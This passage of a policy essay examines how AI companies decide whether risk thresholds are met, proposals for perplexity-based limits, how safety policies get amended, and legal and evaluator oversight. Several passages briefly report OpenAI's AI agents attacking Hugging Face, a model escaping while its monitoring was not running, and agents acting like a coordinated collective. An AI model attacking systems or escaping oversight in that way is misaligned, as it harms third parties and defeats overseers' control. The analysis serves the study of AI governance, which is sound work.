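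Even people with access to the redacted evidence disagreed. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Publishing everything would not necessarily have settled the argument, but it would have let more people join it and let outsiders see that "less than 2" meant 1.97.

### Acting before the answer is clear

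A company in this position has to decide what to do while unsure whether it has reached the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 can be turned into a probability, but this takes some care. METR gave the range no confidence level and said only that such figures would not be surprising, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. The 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is for the benchmark index.

Suppose one nevertheless reads 1.3 to 3 as a 95% interval. Because the quantity is a ratio, it makes sense to use a logarithmic scale, on which going from 1 to 2 is as big a step as going from 2 to 4. The middle of the range is then the square root of 1.3 × 3, which is about 1.97. (This happens to match METR's figure from the private report, but it is a separate calculation.) With a bell curve on that scale:

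*spread (one standard deviation) = (ln 3 − ln 1.3) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.213*

*distance from the middle to 2 = (ln 2 − ln 1.97) ÷ 0.213 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations*

The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 48%. It would still be about 48% if the range were only an 80% interval, because 2 is so close to the middle. The uncertainty about the confidence level matters more for points further out. The chance of exceeding 2.5 would be about 13%, or about 23% if the range were an 80% interval.

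With the narrower benchmark interval, the result depends more on where the curve is centred. Centring it on METR's estimate of 1.9 gives about a 37% chance of exceeding 2, while centring it on the middle of the interval gives about 56%. All of these figures use METR's comparison with the past. The chance that Anthropic had doubled its pace compared with a present without AI would be lower.

Whether 48% is enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that failing to take precautions when the threshold has been crossed costs nine times as much as taking them unnecessarily. If *p* is the chance that the company has crossed the threshold, then:

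*expected cost of waiting = 9 × p*

*expected cost of acting = 1 × (1 − p)*

Waiting and acting have the same expected loss when *p* is 10%, so the company should act at any higher probability. At 48%, the expected loss is 4.3 from waiting and 0.5 from acting. The ratio of nine is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At 48%, acting is better as long as a miss is at least 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Arguing about whether the figure was 1.97 or 2 would make sense only if the two mistakes were almost equally bad.

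This calculation assumes that the precautions work. If they would prevent only half the harm, the company should act at about 18% instead of 10%. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting can be worthwhile if the evidence will come soon, but with benchmark trends it often won't.

A yes-or-no threshold doesn't express a probability of 48% or 10% well. If the company says "not met" at 48%, readers may think the danger is remote when it is almost as likely as not. If it says "met" at 10% so that it can take precautions, the statement will be false nine times out of ten. The company would do better to publish its estimate with the uncertainty and promise to act once the probability passes a stated level. It could then take precautions without claiming that the threshold had been met.

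A single threshold also gives a company near it a strong reason to pick an analysis that keeps the result below it. METR's reasonable alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted to avoid triggering precautions could probably find a defensible method that put it below 2. It would gain less from doing so if the precautions were introduced in steps. Precautions that impose little burden after a false alarm should start early, and more burdensome ones should wait for stronger evidence.

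| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Chance of having crossed at which to act | Best estimate of acceleration at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | 1.2 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 25% | 1.7 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.0 |

The last column assumes the same spread as before. Keeping full logs of what AI systems do inside the company might belong in the top row, and restricting how researchers use those systems might belong lower down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 in September, alongside its model Claude Opus 5.5. On these assumptions, a precaution in the second row would have been due by then. Anthropic already notes in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions.

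### Could one number replace the judgement?

OpenAI has proposed a trigger that would leave much less to interpretation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is, on average, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

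Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. This would be an if-then commitment with a numerical trigger, in which a company promises not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a particular milestone.

Engineers can measure a model's loss during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, before they train it to carry out tasks. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That makes loss a leading indicator, which METR had asked Anthropic for in May. A trigger based on loss would also capture gains that a limit on computing power would miss, because companies can lower their loss by using the same computers more efficiently.

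Loss is only weakly linked to the harm, though. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. One can match losses to abilities in hindsight, but Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A company choosing a limit today would have to guess which abilities would appear just beyond it.

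Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's loss also changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of that progress.

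In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, estimated how much progress would get past such a limit. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best of the open-weight models. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

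If this holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Ivanov points out that halving the speed might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

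Kaplan also objects that a company could game the measure by making its model look worse at prediction than it is, which would keep it within the limit. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It would treat every Z in the test as impossible, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. A real company would use a subtler method, which would be hard to spot for an outsider who saw only the final number.

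Companies would also have to agree on what text to use when measuring loss. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. This looks easier to solve than the other problems. Ivanov adjusted for differences in how models divide up text, tested them on writing published after their training data ended, and got similar results with web pages, code and other material. Outsiders could do the same with the leading companies' models if the companies gave them access. Kaplan's reply includes a role for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

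Those evaluators would still need to test the finished models to see what reinforcement learning had added. They would use the same kinds of benchmark from which METR got answers between 1.1 and 2.9, so even with a limit on perplexity, somebody would have to judge unclear results.

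## Who should be able to change a commitment, and who can enforce it?

A company can escape the consequences of an unclear test result by rewriting its rule, even if outsiders judge the result fairly. Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, and its procedure would have let it publish any of them on the day a model reached a trigger. New laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks but leave them mostly free to change those frameworks.

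### How companies change their rules

Anthropic's procedure for amending its policy has barely changed since version 2.2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text and a change log by the day it takes effect.

The board has to consult the Trust but doesn't need its agreement. The Trust has more influence through board appointments. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally elect a majority of the board. If they objected strongly to an amendment, they could replace the directors who approved it, though that would be a drastic response to a change in a footnote. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

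The policy is supposed to restrain the same people who propose changes to it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report and any model release plans that depend on it, and the officer also interprets unclear parts of the policy. If the policy stands in the way of a release, the two can propose amending it. Outsiders may get no warning, although METR originally proposed in 2023 that companies announce changes in advance.

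OpenAI gives its managers more control. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews changes to the framework and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. A board committee oversees those leaders, but the framework does not require the committee to approve changes. Google DeepMind's framework names internal councils that can approve the response to a dangerous model, but it is much less specific about who must approve a change to the framework itself.

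The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost thirteen months, while the versions Anthropic replaced between February and July 2026 lasted about five weeks each. Some revisions strengthened the policy. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to order an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Others strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In July, Anthropic promised to disclose whenever it redacted part of a public report, but it also stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

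Anthropic has also changed rules after breaking them. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. The extension may well have been right, and outsiders know about the breach only because Anthropic reported it. But if a company relaxes every deadline it misses, it will soon have no demanding deadlines left.

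### The amendment of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only one kind of insider, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the standard was in force.

Anthropic said that the biological danger it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by finding a general way around the model's filters than by stealing the weights. It also argued that employees made little difference to the risk because few of them could carry out such a theft. For its other relevant threshold, on automated research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

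There is a reasonable case for the amendment. It is very hard to protect a system from the engineers who run it, and Anthropic's staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered those engineers. Anthropic settled the question before the release and published the new text with its reasons. OpenAI, by contrast, released its model before explaining what its misalignment rule meant.

The main objection to the change is its timing. None of Anthropic's reasons relied on anything it had learned that month. It had updated the policy on 31 March without making this change, then made it days before a release that depended on the standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, complained at the time that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute.

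The reasons also have gaps. An employee who stole the weights could put them online, which would give many people an unguarded model. Having few employees who could steal the weights makes the risk small only if each is very unlikely to do so. If 50 employees each had a one-in-1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 5%. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance, it would be about 0.05%. The change log includes no estimate of this kind.

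Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have failed the old standard. The narrower standard may be sensible, but Anthropic made that judgment itself, when deciding otherwise could have delayed its product.

### Rules for changing the rules

Several rules could make this kind of amendment easier to trust. Governments have used versions of most of them for decades, though usually with courts to enforce them.

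The simplest option is to require notice before a company loosens a commitment. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice, the May amendment would have taken effect on 13 July. The company would have had to meet the old standard, find interim measures that gave the same assurance, or delay Claude Opus 4's May release by about seven weeks. That would have been a real burden, but a much smaller one than the years-long pause its leaders later feared.

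Written reasons help most when somebody can reject them. In 1981, the US government dropped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify dropping a rule as carefully as making one. The court sent the decision back to the agency because it had hardly considered requiring airbags alone. Anthropic also gives reasons for its amendments, but nobody can reject them and make it reconsider. Outside commenters couldn't do so either, although they might have exposed the gaps in the May reasoning before the release.

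A rule can also make a commitment easier to tighten than to loosen. Under the US Clean Water Act, a regulator generally can't renew a factory's pollution permit on weaker terms. Exceptions include new information that would have justified a weaker limit, technical mistakes, and cases where a factory installed and properly ran the required equipment but still couldn't meet the limit. In that last case, the new limit may be based on what the equipment actually achieved, as long as it is at least as strict as the legal minimum. That exception fits an AI company that has built the promised safeguard and found that it doesn't work well enough.

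If loosening a commitment requires a harder procedure than other changes, somebody has to decide which changes count as loosening. Anthropic called its May 2025 amendment "minor" and described its April 2026 changes as mostly clarifications. A harder procedure gives a company a reason to call more of its changes clarifications, just as a lender may avoid assigning a grade that brings in a reviewer. The Trust would be a better judge of which changes are loosening than the executives who want them. A company may also hesitate to tighten its rules if it expects that loosening them later will be difficult.

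Scheduled reviews are part of what researchers call planned adaptive regulation, in which a regulator arranges in advance to gather evidence and reconsider a rule. In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for examples in American health, safety and environmental regulation and found few. One of the clearest is the Clean Air Act, which requires the government to review its main air quality standards every five years with advice from independent scientists. The government has often missed these deadlines. It set a standard for airborne particles in 1987 and still had not finished the next review by 1994, when a court ordered it to do so in a lawsuit brought by the American Lung Association. It issued tighter standards in 1997. The fixed date worked because outsiders could sue when the government missed it.

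An expiry date pushes a company to decide whether to renew a commitment, but someone also has to choose what happens if the date passes without a decision. American water pollution permits last at most five years. If a factory applies for renewal on time and the regulator is late, the old limits usually stay in force. A safety commitment should also stay in force until a decision is made, because otherwise a company could drop it by doing nothing.

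Two cases from environmental management show why a review triggered by warning signs should require someone to act. To protect the delta smelt, a small Californian fish, officials adopted a plan under which warning signs would prompt a group of experts to meet and recommend action. In 2007, a federal court found the plan inadequate because nothing required anyone to follow the recommendations. In Australia, scientists recorded the decline of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat, for years. By the time the government approved an attempt at captive breeding in 2009, searchers could find only one bat, and they failed to catch it.

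Finally, a company could promise not to loosen a rule while a related trigger is close. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how this might work. While OpenAI was still deciding whether the model was Critical, it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It eventually rated Astra under the existing text. A freeze would have had to let OpenAI add the missing security standard for Critical models but not raise the threshold.

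The company would still decide when to admit that a trigger was close. A freeze that lasted from the start of a model's training until its release would be harder to manipulate. Because the company might train several models at once, any weaker rule should apply only to models whose training began after the company announced the change.

| Rule | What it would have meant in May 2025 | Main weakness |
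|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice before loosening | Claude Opus 4 meets the old standard or waits until July | Also delays the removal of harmful rules |
| Written reasons | No change, because Anthropic gave reasons | The company can give poor ones |
| Outside comment | Critics respond before the release | The company can ignore them |
| Loosening only at scheduled reviews | The change waits for the next review | Mistakes stay in place until then |
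| Expiry dates | Probably no change | Protection may lapse if nobody renews it |
| Weaker rules apply only to later models | Claude Opus 4 has to meet the old standard | The company must keep track of several sets of rules |

Combining notice with the rule about later models seems most promising. Both can work without anyone judging the company's motives, although someone must still decide what counts as loosening a commitment. A company that found a rule dangerous could ask an independent body to waive the delay.

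### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought its requirements close to California's. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

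| Law | When a framework changes | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Record how and why the framework changed, and give the full text to the EU's AI Office within five working days | For breaches of the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

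The American laws hold a company to whatever text is current when it acts. California can fine a company for releasing a model in breach of its framework, even if the company amends the framework a few days later. But if the company amends the framework before the release, it has followed its framework. It then has 30 days from the amendment to publish the change and its reasons, so the public may learn about the change after the model is available.

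EU law gives regulators more grounds to act, because the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the code also agree to keep their frameworks up to date with the state of the art and reassess them at least once a year. A regulator could therefore object to a weak framework even if the company followed it fully. But the European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so its willingness to do this is largely untested.

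A regulator can sometimes hold a company to the earlier version of a commitment. Gateway Learning, an American company that sold reading courses, promised not to share its customers' personal information. It later rented the information to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission argued that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one, and the company settled. This principle is harder to apply to an AI company's safety framework, because the general public gave the company nothing in exchange for it, whereas customers like Gateway's handed over their data in return for a promise.

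### Two sets of promises

Companies can also limit their legal risk by writing a separate document for regulators. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its more detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher argues that the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had followed the framework without learning whether it had kept the more demanding promises in its voluntary policy.

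OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar role. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework included practices beyond legal requirements. California may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the older document.

There may be a good reason to keep the documents separate, because companies would publish fewer ambitious goals if each one became a legal duty. The law still partly covers voluntary policies, since SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could break this rule, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

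The American fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. By comparison, a fine of 3% of yearly turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A company found to have broken the law might also lose customers or face stricter rules.

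Gallagher would go further and no longer let the companies write the standards. In American accounting, a specialist nonprofit writes the rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to know what the best standards are. Both could be right, because a specialist body could revise its standards faster than a legislature could, and developers couldn't rewrite them in the week of a release.

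### What investors can enforce

A company that sells shares to the American public is liable to buyers if its registration statement was materially false or misleading, even if the mistake was innocent. American courts have also let investors sue companies that described something as a possible risk after it had already happened. This liability gave Anthropic a strong reason to keep amending its prospectus as its view of the automated research threshold changed.

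Securities law can therefore make a company disclose a change in its beliefs sooner than it otherwise would. But it punishes companies for describing their safety policies inaccurately, not for weakening them. Broad warnings also protect a company, because they make it harder for investors to argue that it hid a danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning doesn't commit Anthropic to any precaution.

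Investors also sue over what they have lost, so they would have little to claim if a company secretly ignored its safety policy and the share price never fell. A long pause in development might cost them more than the broken promise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue them for failing to do so.

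### Reviewers inside and outside the company

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the conclusion. Anthropic based its November 2026 determination on future models, so on a strict reading the policy might still not require a full review. However, the policy also lists external review among Anthropic's planned responses to the threshold.

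Once a review takes place, its terms are fairly good. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they see almost everything that the public version leaves out. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they agree with its redactions. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer, which makes it harder for executives to choose a friendly one.

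In September 2026, Anthropic went beyond its policy by promising to have evaluators work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had started to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic could not veto the evaluators' conclusions, though it could still require redactions.

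Evaluators who work inside a company can check promises that outsiders can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise while the company is developing it or using it internally. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a good example, because OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, and an embedded evaluator might have noticed the gap. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the work itself, but the OpenAI example supports it.

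Funding is a harder problem. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. There are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

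These evaluators can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but they can't stop it from changing the promise. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer had to be right at least three times in four, and nobody knows whether evaluators meet that standard when they judge a company's reasons for an exception. The promise to embed evaluators is also easy to withdraw, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it in an essay, which has no revision procedure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he said he hoped to formalise such steps and proposed that the law require embedded evaluators.

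### What staff can report

Employees may notice a breach before any evaluator does. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report is about the officer, a board member must receive it. The company promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March 2026, it published a new version of the procedure that also lets staff ask informally whether something would be a breach.

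SB 53 also protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks when they tell the authorities about a substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But if a company breaks only its voluntary policy, an employee may have to show that the breach creates a substantial danger to be protected. And if the board has properly approved a weaker rule, there is no breach to report. Anthropic's staff could still object to the change, because the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

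### The antitrust suit

AI companies could try to enforce each other's promises by signing a contract to delay dangerous models, with penalties for any company that weakened its safeguards. This would address Anthropic's complaint that one company pausing alone achieves little, but competition law makes it risky. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

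On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers treated the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

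The subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, because competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Public statements alone are usually weak evidence of an agreement. But a promise to delay if competitors do the same looks more like an invitation to agree than an unconditional promise does. The suit could therefore discourage the conditional promises that Anthropic now prefers, even if the companies win.

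A government could remove much of this risk by requiring the delay or approving a specific agreement. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety information companies may share, but it would not make their promises enforceable. Until the courts rule, company lawyers have a reason to discourage executives from saying publicly that the industry should slow down.

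## Do public statements about AI risk tie their authors' hands?

Executives who have said that AI is dangerous, safe, near or far away may find it awkward to say something different later. They might be slower to change their minds because of what they said, or only slower to admit that they have. In laboratory experiments, most of the effect of commitment came from simply taking a position, and having an audience added little. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is about political experts.

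### Experts who were wrong

Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 1989 experimental study on bolstering, spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that these experts did only slightly better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

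For some questions, Tetlock also asked how likely an outcome would be if the expert's own understanding of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. This let him work out how far the expert ought to move. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory. She thinks a coup has a 20% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If the coup happens, her confidence should fall to:

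*(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 57%*

Experts whose forecasts had failed changed their views much less than their earlier answers required. Some said that an unforeseeable event had intervened, or that only their timing was off. People who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. Others said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to overestimate a threat than to miss it. Any of these excuses can be true, but experts whose forecasts had come true rarely said that they had almost been wrong.

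Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so fear of public embarrassment can't explain much of this. The experts also remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, which is harder to do when anyone can look the forecasts up.

Regular scoring seems to help forecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament that scored each forecast by squaring the gap between it and the result, so lower scores were better. A forecast of 70% scored 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those judged on their accuracy did better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. This contradicts the older advice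 to judge managers on how they decide, perhaps because the forecasters kept getting results to learn from.

Those were volunteers answering questions that mostly resolved within a year, while questions about AI risk often take longer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people debate threats to humanity for several months. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median among forecasters with excellent records was 0.38%, and the debate barely brought the two groups closer.

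There is some evidence that people at AI companies believe things before they admit them publicly. A year before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Karnofsky was pushing the company to rewrite it. In August 2026, Anthropic privately thought it plausible that its research pace had doubled, but its public report gave the figure only as "less than 2".

### Amodei on slowing down

In January 2026, Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his description of the period ahead as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", because powerful AI was too easy to build and authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. He saw room to slow development slightly if export controls on chips held those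 states back.

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, and he thought similar behavior by more capable agents could be catastrophic.

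Amodei openly said that he had changed his mind "over the last few months", but the earlier view he discussed was from 2023, when he thought a pause "made little sense" because the models were too weak to learn much from. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His opening summary of what had convinced him did not mention the January argument. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign…"* (2026), he admits that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, even though he wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

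His new evidence was real, and anyone could check at least part of it. But it was about how dangerous AI had become, whereas his January objection was that other countries wouldn't stop. On that point, he proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says he argued in November that America had other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This resembles the exception he had allowed in January, so his view of the danger may have changed more than his view of geopolitics.

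In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he still thought "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with his September statement that pacing did not mean halting training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

Still, some objections to pausing also apply to slowing down. Suppose a company spreads two years of progress over three. A foreign rival that keeps its usual pace gains a year, just as it would if the company stopped for a year and then resumed at full speed. If the rival makes a one-year pause infeasible, it should make that slowdown infeasible too. Slowing down has other advantages, such as letting researchers keep studying newer models, but Amodei's argument about authoritarian states applies to both.

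He added that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He did not say there what evidence would convince the company.

The commercial effect of such statements is hard to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing down. An industry-wide slowdown could protect its lead, but slowing down alone would cost it money. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei "has to take this position" that careful companies can make the risks small, because otherwise Anthropic couldn't justify building the technology to improve the industry's standards. This is a reason to look for other evidence, but it applies to any founder who believes in the company's work and doesn't show that Amodei is wrong or insincere.

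### Google DeepMind on AI that builds AI

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the research are being automated but humans remain involved. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

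These statements could both be true, even though they sound contradictory, because AI can greatly speed up one part of a job without doing much for the whole. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in 2025, the lab's AlphaEvolve system made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster and cut total training time by about 1%. An engineer might report a major improvement that someone measuring the whole process would hardly notice.

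The wording is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Faisal notes that the *Financial Times* interview never quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement", which came from the newspaper's summary. The interview also gave no figure for how much AI had helped, so nobody can compare it with the October finding. Neither account of the interview shows him reconciling his remarks with that finding.

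Google had a reason to emphasise different things to different audiences. A finding of significant acceleration in a safety report would raise the question of whether stronger precautions were needed, while investors want to know what Alphabet, Google's parent company, will get for up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* reported that Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a key part of the case for investing. Sekhon also conceded that AI revenue didn't yet support the spending, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. This doesn't prove that either statement was misleading, but a single published estimate, with the same definition for regulators and investors, would have removed most of the doubt.

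### Altman on regulation

Sam Altman's public position has moved back and forth. In February 2023, he wrote that the most advanced AI projects might eventually need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. That May, he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. He also signed a statement that month comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But he also said in May that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

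At the TED conference in April 2025, an interviewer reminded Altman of the licensing proposal. Altman said he had since learned more about how government worked and no longer thought it was quite the right policy. He still wanted outside safety tests for very advanced models. A month later, he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released models would be "disastrous".

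In September 2026, he told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its AI development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). This was close to what he had written in early 2023.

Altman acknowledged his earlier view on licensing only when asked. He said he had learned something about government, which was no reason to think that the models had become less dangerous. In 2023, critics had suspected that licences would protect OpenAI from newer rivals, although Altman had asked the Senate to spare small companies. By 2025, OpenAI had more to gain from releasing models without waiting for approval. The change in 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's decision to delay work on Astra, so there was new evidence, and slowing down would have an obvious downside for the company.

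| Statements | Did the speaker name the earlier view? | New evidence | Possible commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January and September 2026: from "untenable" to slowing down | Partly | Yes, mostly about the danger | Protects a lead if everyone slows |
| Amodei, September and November 2026: slow down but don't pause | Yes, and the view hardly changed | Little | Keeps the business growing |
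| Google DeepMind, October and November 2026 | Not in the accounts of the interview | No figure | Helps to justify spending |
| Altman, 2023 and 2025: from licences to no prior approval | Yes, when asked | About government | Faster releases |
| Altman, 2025 and 2026: towards slowing down | Not in the reported remark | The Hugging Face attack and Astra | Unclear |

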